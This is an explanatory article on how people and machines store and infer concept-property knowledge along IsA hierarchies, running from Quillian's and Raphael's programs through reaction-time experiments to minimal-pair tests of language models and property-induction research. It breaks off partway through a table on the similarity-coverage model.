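# Concept-property knowledge and the IsA relation: from experiments on human memory to tests of machine reasoning

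## Concepts, properties and the IsA relation

People know general facts about kinds of things, such as that canaries are birds, birds have feathers and animals breathe. Psychologists call the store of this knowledge semantic memory, as distinct from memory for particular events. Since the 1960s they have argued over how the mind organises it. The mind might hold a hierarchy of kinds and reason along it, or it might compare kinds by how similar they are. Computer scientists faced the same problem in that decade, because a program that answers questions also needs general knowledge. Researchers now run related tests on language models, which are networks that learn to predict text.

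A concept is the mental representation of a kind of thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) notes that some researchers use the word for the representation itself and others for all the information a person has about the kind. The first use is more convenient because two people can share the concept PENGUIN (capitals mark concepts) while remembering different facts about penguins. In a computer program, a concept is whatever plays the same role, such as a node in a network.

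A property is something true or false of a concept, such as "can fly" or "has feathers". The IsA relation, which linguists call hypernymy, links a kind to a more general kind that includes it, as in "a canary is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". The more general kind is the superordinate and the more specific one is the subordinate. These labels are relative, so BIRD is a superordinate of CANARY and a subordinate of ANIMAL. The relation is also transitive, so if every canary is a bird and every bird is an animal, then every canary is an animal.

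A tree of four concepts is enough to show how this works.

| Concept | IsA link to | Properties attached |
|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL | none (top of the tree) | breathes, eats |
| BIRD | ANIMAL | has feathers, can fly |
| CANARY | BIRD | is yellow, can sing |
| PENGUIN | BIRD | cannot fly, can swim |

### Storing a fact or inferring it

The tree does not list "breathes" beside CANARY, but anyone who has the tree can work out that canaries breathe by following one IsA link from CANARY to BIRD and another from BIRD to ANIMAL, where the property is listed. This is called property inheritance, because a subordinate gets a property from its superordinate. The alternative is to list "breathes" beside CANARY, PENGUIN, BIRD and every other kind of animal as well, so that a single look-up is enough.

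Both designs give the same answers, but they differ in storage and speed. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, point out that someone who had to learn separately that Scottish terriers have skin, livers and all their other biological properties might never get as far as learning about Airedales. A memory that covers 150 kinds of animal needs 150 entries for "breathes" under the second design but only one under the first, plus some IsA links it would need anyway. Psychologists call this saving cognitive economy. The first design takes more time, however, because inferences have to follow the links.

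Raphael's *SIR* (1964) showed the trade-off between storage and speed in a working program. SIR (Semantic Information Retriever) took in statements in simple English and answered questions about them. In one demonstration, Raphael entered twelve statements about a man named John and the classes he belonged to. They included "John is a tech-man", "every tech-man is a student", "every student is a bright-person" and the redundant "John is a bright-person". A command named STREAMLINE then deleted six links that the program could derive from the others. SIR could still answer the same questions, but some answers took significantly longer. Getting from John to "bright-person", for example, now took three links instead of one. Collins and Quillian looked for the same kind of delay in human reaction times in 1969.

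A mind could store some properties of concepts directly and infer others. As Murphy and colleagues observe, someone with long experience of killer whales may well have stored the fact that they breathe air, whereas hardly anyone has stored that fact about robins. People could therefore answer the same kind of question by look-up in one case and by inference in another, and the method could differ from person to person.

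People could also judge category membership without IsA links, by comparing features. To decide whether an Airedale is an animal, a person could list the features common to animals (they move, breathe and reproduce) and check whether Airedales have them. On this account, people categorise by similarity, and the hierarchy is only implicit in the overlap between features. This would also explain typicality, the degree to which people judge a member to be a good example of its category. People categorise atypical members, such as penguins among birds, more slowly and less accurately than typical ones, such as robins.

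### Quillian's memory program

The idea of storing a fact once and inferring the rest came into psychology from a computer program. In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) looked for a format in which a machine could store the meanings of words and use them much as people do. He noted that a person asked to say everything he knew about machines, and then to elaborate on each statement in turn, could go on for days. He argued that a memory of that size should store facts only "when these cannot otherwise be generated or inferred".

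The program's memory is a network. Each word meaning has exactly one "type" node, which heads its definition. The definition consists of "token" nodes, each of which points to the type node of the concept it mentions. The definition of PLANT can therefore mention food without repeating what food is. Quillian used six kinds of labelled link within definitions because plain associations, which record only that two things go together, had proved too limited to capture what dictionary definitions express. One of the six is an IsA link, which leads from a subclass to its superclass.

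To compare two words, the program searches outward from their type nodes, alternating between the two and tagging each node it reaches with the word that search started from. When it reaches a node already tagged with the other word, it has found a connection. It then traces the path or paths back and turns them into rough English. Given PLANT and LIVE, it produced the output that a plant gets food from air, and that this food is something a being has to take into itself to keep alive. Nobody had entered this combination; the program took the first part from the definition of "plant" and the second from the definition of "food".

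Quillian used a simple case to separate retrieval from inference. If a machine is given "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C", it is only retrieving when it reports that A is greater than B, but it makes an inference when it adds that A is greater than C. The program made inferences of this kind, though only with memories of no more than fifty or sixty definitions.

Quillian stressed that this network had no predetermined hierarchy of superclasses and subclasses, and that any word could head its own hierarchy when a search began there. The successor program, described in *The Teachable Language Comprehender* (Quillian, 1969), made the IsA link compulsory. Every concept began with a pointer to its "superset", the more general concept, followed by any properties that distinguish it. CLIENT, for example, is PERSON plus the property of employing a professional. *Capturing Concepts in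 a Semantic Net* (Bell and Quillian, 1969), a manual for the format, gives a chain from Joe Smith to man to person to animal.

The program uses the IsA link to interpret the phrase "lawyer's client". It goes to CLIENT, finds the property "employs a professional", and searches the phrase for a word that could fill either part of that property. No word matches "employs", but "lawyer" can stand for the professional because the memory defines a lawyer as a kind of professional. The program then confirms the match by checking the grammar (the possessive ending, with "client" directly after it) and concludes that the client employs the lawyer, although the phrase doesn't mention employment.

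### Birds fly, penguins do not

The statements "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict one another if "birds fly" means that every bird flies. People accept all three because they treat "birds fly" as a default, a rule that applies unless something more specific overrides it. Murphy and colleagues credit Quillian's 1968 account of semantic memory with the "default hierarchy", in which lower branches can hold exceptions to information in higher ones.

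Raphael had already built such a rule into SIR and named it the exception principle. The program checks what it has stored about an individual before it checks the sets the individual belongs to. In one conversation, the user gave SIR general facts about people, hands and fingers, told it that Tom and Harry were boys, and then told it that Tom had nine fingers. SIR answered that Tom had nine fingers and Harry had ten.

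The same procedure works for the penguin. A search for "can fly" that starts at PENGUIN finds "cannot fly" immediately and stops before reaching BIRD. A search that starts at CANARY finds nothing about flight, moves up one link to BIRD and returns "can fly". The order of the search is essential because, as Raphael acknowledged, SIR's stored facts and deduction rules may be inconsistent from the standpoint of formal logic, and different orders can produce different answers.

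Bell and Quillian also used a numeral to record how often a property holds, so that a coder could enter a telephone as "usually black". This turns "birds fly" into "birds usually fly", which is true, but the memory must still store the specific fact that penguins do not fly.

### Neighbouring ideas: induction and association

In inheritance, a category takes on the properties of a broader category to which an IsA link connects it. If all animals breathe and canaries are animals, canaries must breathe. If birds fly only by default, canaries fly unless there is an exception. Property induction extends a property from one category to another when the conclusion does not follow logically. Someone who learns that robins are prone to a disease may suspect that sparrows are too, but neither kind includes the other, and the suspicion could easily be wrong.

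Murphy and colleagues give an example that isolates inheritance well. A friend gets a new kind of dog called a "muffelet". The listener has never heard the name and so has no stored facts about muffelets, but can immediately conclude that they have four legs, breathe and probably bark. Experiments also use invented words to isolate inheritance.

Two concepts can also be related by taxonomic similarity or by association. DOG and WOLF have high taxonomic similarity because they lie near each other in a hierarchy of kinds and share many properties. DOG and BONE are associated because people meet and mention them together, but a bone is not an animal, and the association implies nothing about what dogs are made of or can do. The two relations often coincide. Dogs and cats, for example, are both mammals and appear in the same sentences, so a test that uses only such pairs cannot distinguish taxonomic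 similarity from association.

*WordNet* (Miller, Fellbaum and colleagues, 1988) is an electronic dictionary, based on theories of how people remember words, that links word senses by relations such as hypernymy (IsA). The IsA links form a hierarchy of nouns, from which a program can calculate how close two concepts are. Association has to be measured from another source, usually counts of which words occur near each other in large collections of text. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), a test of property knowledge in language models, uses both kinds of measure to choose false items.

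### Testing a language model without a question

A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so an experimenter can test it without asking it anything. It is enough to compare two numbers:

log p("can fly" | "A robin") and log p("can fly" | "A penguin")

The upright bar means "given", so the first number is the logarithm of the probability that "can fly" comes next after "A robin". The model computes this probability word by word. Suppose, with invented figures, that "can" has probability 0.05 after "A robin" and "fly" has probability 0.10 after "A robin can". The phrase then has probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and its natural logarithm is about −5.3. If the corresponding figures for the penguin are 0.04 and 0.03, the probability is 0.0012 and its logarithm about −6.7. The robin's number is higher, so the model ranks the true sentence above the false one. Taking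 logarithms turns long products of small numbers into sums without changing the ranking. For models that fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, Misra and colleagues use an approximation built from the model's predictions for hidden words.

"A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly" form a minimal pair because they differ only in the element under test, and only the first is true. PENGUIN is the negative sample, the concept that lacks the property. Both sentences use the same property phrase, and only that phrase's probability is scored, because a score for the whole sentence would also reflect how common the words "robin" and "penguin" are.

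Earlier tests often had models fill a gap, as in "Ravens can ___". Misra and colleagues object that such a gap has many correct fillers, so the result depends on which one the experimenter had in mind, and that the standard version allows only one-word answers. A minimal pair avoids both problems by only comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences. The model can therefore give "A robin can fly" the higher probability and still give "A penguin can fly" a fairly high one.

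An item counts as correct when the true concept gets the higher number, and accuracy is the share of correct items. Chance is 50%, because a procedure whose preferences were unrelated to the property would pick the true concept about half the time. A score well above 50% means that the model prefers the true concept more often than luck would explain, but it doesn't establish why.

A model may correctly judge that robins can fly for at least four reasons. It may have stored the fact from its training text, inferred it from the link between ROBIN and BIRD, relied on the robin's similarity to other things that fly, or merely associated the words "robin" and "fly". If the negative sample is TABLE, all four routes lead to the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model took. PENGUIN is a harder negative sample, but it doesn't isolate inference either. Both birds inherit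 flight from BIRD, so inheritance alone produces a tie, and the model also needs some way to treat penguins as an exception. An invented name rules out a stored fact about the thing named, but given "A dax is a robin", the model could still rely on the association between "robin" and "can fly". Each experiment is therefore informative only to the extent that its items make these routes lead to different answers.

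## Reaction-time tests of category hierarchies in memory

Almost every adult knows that canaries have skin, so a correct answer doesn't show how people store the fact. Collins, a cognitive psychologist, and Quillian instead measured how long people took to answer. Their *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory* (1969) treated Quillian's computer model of memory as a hypothesis about people. If a person stores "has skin" only with ANIMAL, confirming that a canary has skin requires following two IsA links, which should take longer than confirming that a canary can sing.

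### The Collins and Quillian experiment

Participants read short sentences, each stating a property or category of its subject, and pressed one button for "true" and another for "false". Collins and Quillian varied the number of IsA links between the subject and the information that would confirm the sentence.

| IsA links to follow | Property sentence | Category sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A canary can sing | A canary is a canary |
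| 1 | A canary can fly | A canary is a bird |
| 2 | A canary has skin | A canary is an animal |

Baylor University's *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a laboratory manual for psychology students, describes the search that Collins and Quillian assumed. It starts at the concept that the subject of the sentence names and moves up one IsA link at a time until it finds a match. If every move takes the same time, the total time for a true sentence is

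T(n) = T₀ + kn

where n is the number of links, k is the time per link, and T₀ covers everything else, such as reading the sentence and pressing the button. T₀ can differ between the two kinds of sentence, because looking up a property may be extra work. But k should be the same for both, since both searches climb the same links.

The results matched this prediction. Baylor University puts k at about 75 milliseconds (ms) for both property and category sentences. At that rate, people need about 150 ms longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that it can sing. This slowdown with each additional link is called the distance effect. The zero-link category sentences are the weakest part of the evidence, because people can accept "A canary is a canary" just by noticing that the same word appears twice.

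Collins and Quillian then used the response times to infer where properties are stored. People took longer over "has skin" than over "can fly", so the search for "has skin" must have crossed more links. If "has skin" were stored with CANARY or BIRD, the search would have stopped there. They concluded that the property is stored higher in the hierarchy and that people infer that canaries have it.

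This argument works only if the sentences don't differ in anything else that affects reaction time. Once the search reaches ANIMAL, "has skin" must be as easy to find there as "can sing" is at CANARY. The participants' hierarchy must also match the one the experimenters drew. Murphy and colleagues point out that people may have unnamed categories, such as four-legged mammals, which would make the experimenters' count of links wrong.

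The formula covers only true sentences. People can recognize that a sentence is false in many ways. In an example from Baylor University, a person could reject "A shark plays basketball" because sharks have no arms or because the ocean has no basketball courts. Collins and Quillian considered three accounts of how people reject false sentences, but according to Murphy and colleagues, none received strong support.

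The false sentences determine what participants must do to answer the true ones correctly. If every false sentence were as odd as the one about basketball, participants could press "true" whenever the two terms seemed related, without consulting any hierarchy. Collins and Quillian made this shortcut less reliable by pairing the subject of a sentence with a category close to the correct one. "A canary is a fish" would be an example.

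### Association, typicality and reversals

Conrad, in *Cognitive Economy in Semantic Memory* (1972), challenged the assumption that the sentences differed only in distance. People describing a canary will probably mention that it sings and is yellow, but may never mention its skin. Conrad asked people to describe concepts and counted how often they mentioned each property. The properties that Collins and Quillian had placed close to a concept were mostly ones people mentioned often. When Conrad varied frequency and distance separately, verification times depended on frequency, and distance made little difference.

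The two explanations lead to different predictions for the sentence "An elephant has skin". Skin is a property of animals in general, so on the network account confirming the sentence should require two links (from ELEPHANT to MAMMAL to ANIMAL), the same number as "A canary has skin". But an elephant's skin is conspicuous, and people are much more likely to mention it than a canary's. If association with the concept determines the time, they should confirm the elephant sentence faster.

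Conrad's result makes it hard to infer how properties are stored from response times. A memory that lists "has skin" beside every animal, but links it only weakly to CANARY, would produce the same delay as a memory that lists it once beside ANIMAL. The times in the 1969 experiment are therefore compatible with economical storage, but they can't show that people store properties that way.

For category sentences, the formula gives the same time for a robin and a penguin because both are one link from BIRD, yet people are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird. Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, give the example that if people judge an apple to be a more typical fruit than a strawberry, they should verify "An apple is a fruit" faster than "A strawberry is a fruit". A University of Minnesota textbook notes that the uniformity of the hierarchical model makes such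 differences hard to explain.

Category size also increases with distance up the hierarchy. Loterre, an online thesaurus of scientific terms, lists the faster response to "The canary is a bird" than to "The canary is an animal" as a category size effect, and notes that the order sometimes reverses. Rips, Shoben and Smith reported such a reversal in 1973: people were faster to confirm that familiar mammals were animals than that they were mammals.

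The reversal contradicts the formula. If the path runs from DOG to MAMMAL to ANIMAL, reaching MAMMAL takes T₀ + k and reaching ANIMAL takes T₀ + 2k, so no positive value of k makes the longer path faster. A defender of the network can plausibly reply that people also have a direct link from DOG to ANIMAL, because children learn that dogs are animals long before they hear the word "mammal". Such a link would be redundant, like those Raphael's program deleted to save space. But if researchers can add a direct link whenever a measured time doesn't fit the formula, the network no longer predicts a distance effect.

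Some category judgments are also not transitive, as a later section explains, which is hard to explain if people simply follow IsA links.

### The feature-comparison model

Smith, Shoben and Rips (1974) proposed a model that needs no IsA links. Each concept is a set of features. Some are defining, which means that anything in the category must have them. Others are characteristic, which means that typical members have them but others may not. To judge a sentence such as "A robin is a bird", a person goes through up to two stages:

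1. Compare all the features of the two concepts and arrive at an overall similarity. If it is above an upper threshold, answer "true" immediately. If it is below a lower threshold, answer "false" immediately.
2. If the similarity lies between the thresholds, check only the defining features of the category. Answer "true" if the subject has them all and "false" if it lacks one.

In this invented example, the defining features of BIRD are having feathers and a beak and laying eggs, and its characteristic features are flying, being small, perching in trees and singing. Similarity is the share of these seven features that the subject has, and the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75.

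"A robin is a bird" is easy to verify. The robin has all seven features, so its similarity is 1.00 and the person answers "true" without checking further. "A penguin is a bird" is hard to verify. The penguin has only the three defining features, so its similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. This lies between the thresholds, so the person has to check the defining features separately. The penguin has feathers, has a beak and lays eggs, so the person again answers "true", but takes longer.

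The same procedure can produce a reversal. For example, the defining features of ANIMAL might be breathing, moving and eating, and its characteristic features might be living on the ground and being fairly large.

| Sentence | Features shared | Similarity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | true, after stage 1 |
| A robin is an animal | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | true, after stage 2 |
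| A penguin is a bird | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | true, after stage 2 |
| A penguin is an animal | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | true, after stage 1 |
| A bat is a bird | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | false, after stage 2 |
| A table is a bird | 0 of 7 | 0.00 | false, after stage 1 |

Responses are faster for the nearer category with the robin, which looks like a distance effect, but faster for the more distant category with the penguin. The procedure produces both results without counting links. Murphy and colleagues use the same pair of penguin sentences to make the point that the order can reverse if a penguin's features overlap more with those of a typical animal than with those of a typical bird. It was easy to choose feature lists that made the example above work, so a real test needs an independent measure of similarity, such as people's ratings.

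The table also shows why the choice of false items matters. If all the false sentences were like "A table is a bird", people could reject them using overall similarity alone. To reject "A bat is a bird", they have to check the defining features. The section on COMPS discusses this effect of related false items again.

A list of features becomes a network if a line is drawn from each feature to the concept. Shoben and colleagues argue that the more important difference between the network and feature models is in what people store and what they compute. In the network model, a person has stored the proposition that a robin is a bird and only needs to find it. In the feature model, the person has stored the features of robins and of birds, and works out the category relation from them.

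Both models need stored knowledge and inference. Quillian's network stores category membership and infers properties from it, while the feature model stores properties and infers category membership. Shoben and colleagues note that nobody supposes people have memorised that Julius Caesar was a living thing, so a network model needs a rule that derives this from his being a person and people being alive.

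The feature model's weak point is its reliance on defining features. Murphy and colleagues report that researchers have generally rejected the idea that ordinary concepts have defining features, although models based on similarity have remained popular. Without these features, stage 2 has nothing to check, and some other rule must decide the hard cases.

### What Collins and Loftus conceded

Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, kept the network but changed how it worked, adding assumptions to account for Conrad's experiments and typicality. They also argued that critics had misunderstood parts of Quillian's theory. In the revised theory, activation spreads outward from the concepts in a sentence until the paths meet, much as the tags did in Quillian's program.

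The main concession in the revised network models was to make some paths more accessible than others. Shoben and colleagues explain that a path's accessibility depended on how often the connected terms occur together. This accounts for the difference between apple and strawberry if people encounter "apple" with "fruit" more often than "strawberry" with "fruit". Collins and Loftus rejected the strict form of cognitive economy. On their account, a person who learns that robins fly, and later learns that birds in general do, need not erase the fact about robins. In their model, people can also combine several kinds of evidence when judging category membership, including a comparison of properties.

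The formula now has a separate time for each link:

T = T₀ + k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

If every link takes the same time to cross, a path of two links always takes longer than a path of one, but if the times differ, two strong links can be faster than one weak link. The revised theory can therefore accommodate Conrad's results, typicality and reversals, but researchers can no longer predict the order of reaction times from the number of links. To test the theory, they need to measure the strength of each link separately from the reaction times they want to explain.

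The two theories also explain typicality differently. Shoben and colleagues observe that feature models attribute it to similarity, whereas most network models attribute it to how often the terms occur together. The previous section called these two relations taxonomic similarity and association. They are hard to separate because people often mention a category together with its typical members.

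Hampton (1997) did find a way to separate them. According to Murphy and colleagues, the study found that how quickly people categorised an item depended independently on how often people produced it as a member of the category and on how typical they judged it to be. A priming task removed the effect of production frequency, while changing the difficulty of the task altered the effect of typicality. This suggests that people use both stored associations and similarity. Chang's 1986 review had already concluded that no existing model explained all the findings.

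### Teaching people new hierarchies

Most of these disputes arise because experimenters can't control what people already know about canaries and dogs. In a 1972 experiment, Smith, Haviland, Buckley and Sack taught people new properties, but about familiar categories such as hawk, bird and animal. Murphy and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching people entire hierarchies of things they had never encountered. Each hierarchy had four levels, so a true sentence could span one, two or three links.

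In the first experiment, 24 students at New York University studied shapes that differed in texture, colour, size and position on the screen. They knew they would be tested on the features, but nobody told them that the features formed a hierarchy. In one version, every dotted shape was green, every green shape was large, and every large shape was on the left. The students saw each of ten kinds of shape three times, and then judged sentences such as "All dotted things are green" (one link) and "All dotted things are left" (three links).

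Murphy and colleagues made each false sentence by replacing a term in a true one with its nearest neighbour in the hierarchy. If "All starred things are brown" was true, for example, the matching false sentence was "All starred things are blue". Students therefore couldn't do well by rejecting only pairs from distant parts of the hierarchy. Every term also appeared equally often in true and false sentences, so it didn't help to learn that certain words usually went with "true".

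Times rose with the level of the subject term. For true sentences that spanned one link, they averaged 2157 ms when the subject was at the lowest level, 2525 ms at the second level and 2746 ms at the third. Distance had no reliable effect. With the subject at the lowest level, the averages were 2196, 2386 and 2382 ms for one, two and three links. (The two figures for the lowest level at one link differ because the analysis of levels left out four students with missing data.)

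Murphy and colleagues conclude that the students remembered individual shapes and checked them. To confirm that all dotted things are green, a student recalls the dotted shapes and looks for one that isn't green. There are four times as many large shapes as dotted ones, so "All large things are left" takes longer to confirm. The number of links doesn't matter, because each dotted shape a student recalls is green, large and on the left.

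Reaction times rose with level on average, but not consistently. They were 2721, 3044 and 3846 ms in the version with position at the top of the hierarchy, but 1781, 2178 and 2012 ms in the version with size at the top, where students responded faster at the third level than at the second. Students got only 57% of the true third-level sentences right. In the version with position at the top, four students got none of the highest-level sentences right, probably because they confused left and right, but excluding these students did not change the overall pattern.

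The absence of a distance effect also calls for caution. The average rose by 190 ms between one link and two, more than twice the 75 ms that Collins and Quillian found per link, but the statistical test could not distinguish this rise from chance. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect as small as the original one. The next two experiments provide stronger evidence because distance had a reliable effect in them, opposite to the predicted direction.

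The second experiment used ordinary categories. Students learned invented names for drawings of bugs that differed in shape, pattern, legs and colour. For example, all angular bugs were LAMMELs. RELs were a kind of LAMMEL, WAMMERs a kind of REL, and VADUSes a kind of WAMMER. VADUSes were angular, striped and green, with four rear legs. Some students learned the most specific names first and others the most general. All of them practised until they could name every bug at each level without error. Nobody taught them that VADUSes were LAMMELs, but they could see the same bugs under both names. Murphy and colleagues analysed the results of the 23 of 33 students who scored at least 85% in the tests.

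These students confirmed the most distant relations fastest, probably because the general categories had fewer features. A student only has to check that VADUSes are angular to decide whether they are LAMMELs, but has to check their shape, pattern and legs to decide whether they are WAMMERs. This agrees with the feature-comparison approach and with Rogers and McClelland's neural network model of semantic memory, discussed further in a later section.

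In the third experiment, 20 students learned only a hierarchy of names. They studied a tree diagram level by level and had to redraw it from memory with every name in the right place. They knew, for example, that VADUSes came under WAMMERs, but not what either was. The students again answered fastest about the most distant relations, even though this task seems a good place to find people answering by moving up the tree, if they ever do.

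Features can't explain this result, because the students had learned none. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the students remembered which half of the diagram each name was in. All the categories under one top-level name were on the left and all those under the other were on the right, so a student could judge a three-link sentence by checking whether both names were on the same side. This shortcut works only for the top level. If the students used it, the similar results of the second and third experiments may be a coincidence.

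The fourth experiment kept the hierarchy and test format of the second and third but removed both the pictures and the diagram. Twenty-two students memorised sixteen sentences such as "All PIMs are BOTs", each giving one IsA link between two invented names. They practised by filling in the second name when they saw the first. Murphy and colleagues told them that the names stood for nested categories and, just before the final test, reminded them that such relations are transitive.

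The table gives average times in milliseconds for true sentences whose subject was at the lowest level, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets. "Bottom-up" means that students learned the most specific level first.

| What students learned | Order of learning | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | not varied | 2196 (72%) | 2386 (76%) | 2382 (78%) |
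| Names of bugs | bottom-up | 3465 (83%) | 3340 (86%) | 2907 (88%) |
| Names of bugs | top-down | 4244 (79%) | 4393 (83%) | 3208 (91%) |
| Tree diagram of names | bottom-up | 4872 (84%) | 5761 (65%) | 3807 (89%) |
| Tree diagram of names | top-down | 5711 (81%) | 4641 (85%) | 3694 (94%) |
| Pairs of names by rote | bottom-up | 3152 (89%) | 4945 (80%) | 6896 (77%) |
| Pairs of names by rote | top-down | 3364 (85%) | 5604 (54%) | 6965 (61%) |

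Only the students who memorised pairs produced the pattern that Collins and Quillian had predicted. Averaged over both orders of learning, their times rose from 3.3 seconds for one link to 5.3 for two and 6.9 for three. The rise from two links to three was statistically reliable, and it is the better evidence for the prediction because the students had seen neither kind of sentence before. The rise from one link to two proves little, since the students had memorised the one-link sentences and any theory would predict faster times for those.

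The top-down group accepted only 54% of the true two-link sentences but correctly rejected 81% of the false ones, so they seem to have answered "false" when unsure rather than guessing. Because they rejected so many true sentences, the average times for true sentences come only from the fraction of inferences that succeeded.

One other row has weak evidence of a distance effect. Students who learned the tree diagram from the bottom up took longer over two links than over one (5761 against 4872 ms) and made many more mistakes. The other group showed the opposite, so there is no consistent trend. Still, some of these students may have followed links when the left-right shortcut did not help them.

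### Why people might avoid inference

Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason along it, but do so only when they have no better method. If memory is plentiful and quick answers are useful, storing facts redundantly or comparing features makes more sense than repeatedly working out the same conclusion. The researchers call hierarchical inference "a slow and onerous" way of retrieving information, and suspect that people don't usually use it in everyday life.

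The contrast between the last three experiments is good evidence for the first half of this conclusion. The names, the hierarchy and the test questions were nearly identical, and only the method of learning changed. The distance effect appeared when students had only pairwise links, which is the kind of memory Collins and Quillian had assumed. However, the students had just heard a reminder that category relations are transitive. The experiment shows that people can chain IsA links when an experimenter tells them how, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted.

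The second half of the claim, that people avoid such inference, is harder to establish. The students who learned the shapes or the bugs may never have formed a hierarchy from which to infer anything. The students who learned the tree diagram are better evidence because they could reproduce the entire hierarchy. But the left-right shortcut gives the right answer only because the diagram put each branch on its own side, so a student who used it was still relying on the hierarchy as drawn.

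All four experiments also tested knowledge that was at most a few hours old. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that people might organise a larger hierarchy differently if they learned it over several days. They guess that practice would make all the answers faster and reduce the differences between them, but would not bring back the distance effect. As support, they cite research in which people seem to classify pictures of familiar objects directly as animals or vehicles, without first identifying them as sparrows or trucks.

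### The muffelet as a test

People have to use inference for the muffelet, the friend's new kind of dog from the previous section, because the listener knows only that it is a dog. Murphy and colleagues accept that the listener probably reasons as Quillian described, and a model that consists only of stored feature lists cannot explain how.

The example supports their claim that hierarchical inference is possible, but it fits less well with the claim that such inference is slow and onerous. They remark that hardly anyone would be puzzled to hear that the muffelet had chewed up some slippers. Understanding this doesn't seem to take the five to seven seconds that students needed for two or three links between invented names.

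The difference may come from how well people know the links. In the fourth experiment, times rose by about 1.8 seconds per link, 24 times the 75 ms of the 1969 experiment. At each step the students had to recall an arbitrary pair of nonsense words they had just memorised, and even when a test sentence repeated one of those pairs, they were right only 87% of the time. Much of the 1.8 seconds could be time spent recalling a poorly learned pair. If so, the experiment shows that people follow links one after another, but it overstates how long they take to follow familiar ones.

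The muffelet example also needs only one new link, from MUFFELET to DOG. The listener already knows a lot about dogs, and may store "barks", "has four legs" and "breathes" with DOG, so the example doesn't show that the listener goes on to MAMMAL or ANIMAL. The listener might also imagine a typical dog and answer from that image. This would still be property inheritance, but with a single step followed by the kind of direct retrieval that Murphy and colleagues think people prefer.

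Reaction times would not easily settle this. If people confirm "A muffelet barks" faster than "A muffelet has skin", Collins and Quillian could attribute the difference to the additional links from DOG to ANIMAL, while Conrad could attribute it to the strong association between dogs and barking.

A more convincing example of a longer inference involves properties that people have never had reason to notice. Murphy and colleagues observe that people have seen hundreds of squirrels without noticing whether they were breathing, yet are sure that all squirrels breathe. Memories of those squirrels can't justify this certainty. People more likely infer it from their beliefs that mammals breathe air and that squirrels are mammals. Deciding whether wombats have heart valves requires a similar inference. In both cases, people are familiar with the kind of animal but have to infer the property from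 a more general category.

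## How people judge whether a property carries over between categories

Timing people's answers did not settle how they know that wombats have heart valves. In other experiments, the experimenter tells participants that one category has a property and asks how likely another category is to have it too. The property is usually one that participants know nothing about, such as having sesamoid bones. Psychologists call such properties "blank" and use them, like invented names, to keep people from answering with a stored fact.

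*Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000), a review of 25 years of this research, traces the method to a 1975 study by Rips. Participants imagined a small island on which every member of one species had a new contagious disease, and estimated what proportion of various other species would have it. Their estimates were higher when the two species were similar, so a disease of rabbits seemed more likely to affect dogs than bears. Estimates were also higher when the disease began in a typical species, such as the blue jay, than in an atypical one, such as the goose. Similarity and typicality each had a separate effect. The typicality of the species whose risk people were estimating made no difference.

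### Arguments about sesamoid bones

In *Category-Based Induction*, Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990) had people compare arguments. Each argument has one or more premises, which participants take as true, and a conclusion. An argument is strong if its premises make the conclusion seem probable. The table gives an example of each main finding. The property is the same throughout an argument, so "robins, so sparrows" stands for "Robins have sesamoid bones, so sparrows have sesamoid bones".

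| Finding | Judged stronger | Judged weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins, so sparrows | Robins, so ostriches |
| Typicality | Robins, so all birds | Penguins, so all birds |
| Diversity | Hippos and hamsters, so all mammals | Hippos and rhinos, so all mammals |
| Non-monotonicity | Crows and peacocks, so all birds | Crows, peacocks and rabbits, so all birds |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robins, so all birds | Robins, so ostriches |

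Most of these preferences are reasonable. Hippos and rhinos might share a property because both are large and thick-skinned, whereas a property shared by hippos and hamsters probably has little to do with size. Non-monotonicity means an extra premise can weaken an argument. Perhaps mentioning rabbits makes people wonder whether the property has anything to do with being a bird.

The inclusion fallacy is different because it conflicts with logic. If all birds have sesamoid bones, then ostriches have them, so the conclusion about all birds can't be more probable than the one about ostriches. Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, make the error easier to see by rewording "all birds" as "all ostriches, and all other birds", which includes the conclusion about ostriches and adds to it.

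### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues explained all of these findings with one formula:

strength = α × SIM + (1 − α) × COV

- SIM is the similarity between the premise category and the conclusion category. If there are several premises, only the most similar one counts.
- COV, or coverage, measures how well the premises represent a wider category. To calculate it, take the most specific category that includes every category in the argument. For each of its members, find the similarity to the nearest premise category, and then average these numbers.
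- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight a person gives to similarity as against coverage.

If the conclusion is about a general category, such as all birds, SIM is also an average over that category's members.

Suppose there are only four kinds of bird, with these invented similarities on a scale from 0 to 1, and that α is 0.5.

| | Robin | Sparrow | Duck | Ostrich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
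| Robin | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Duck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ostrich | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

For "robins, so ostriches", SIM is 0.2. The most specific category that includes both is BIRD, and its four members have similarities to robins of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average is 0.65, so

strength = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.425

For "robins, so all birds", COV is again 0.65. SIM is now the same average, because the conclusion is about birds in general, so the strength is 0.65. The formula therefore reproduces the inclusion fallacy for any α above 0, since both arguments have the same coverage and robins resemble the average bird more than they resemble ostriches.

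The same similarities also produce the other findings.

| Argument | SIM | COV | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins, so sparrows | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.775 |
| Robins, so ostriches | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.425 |
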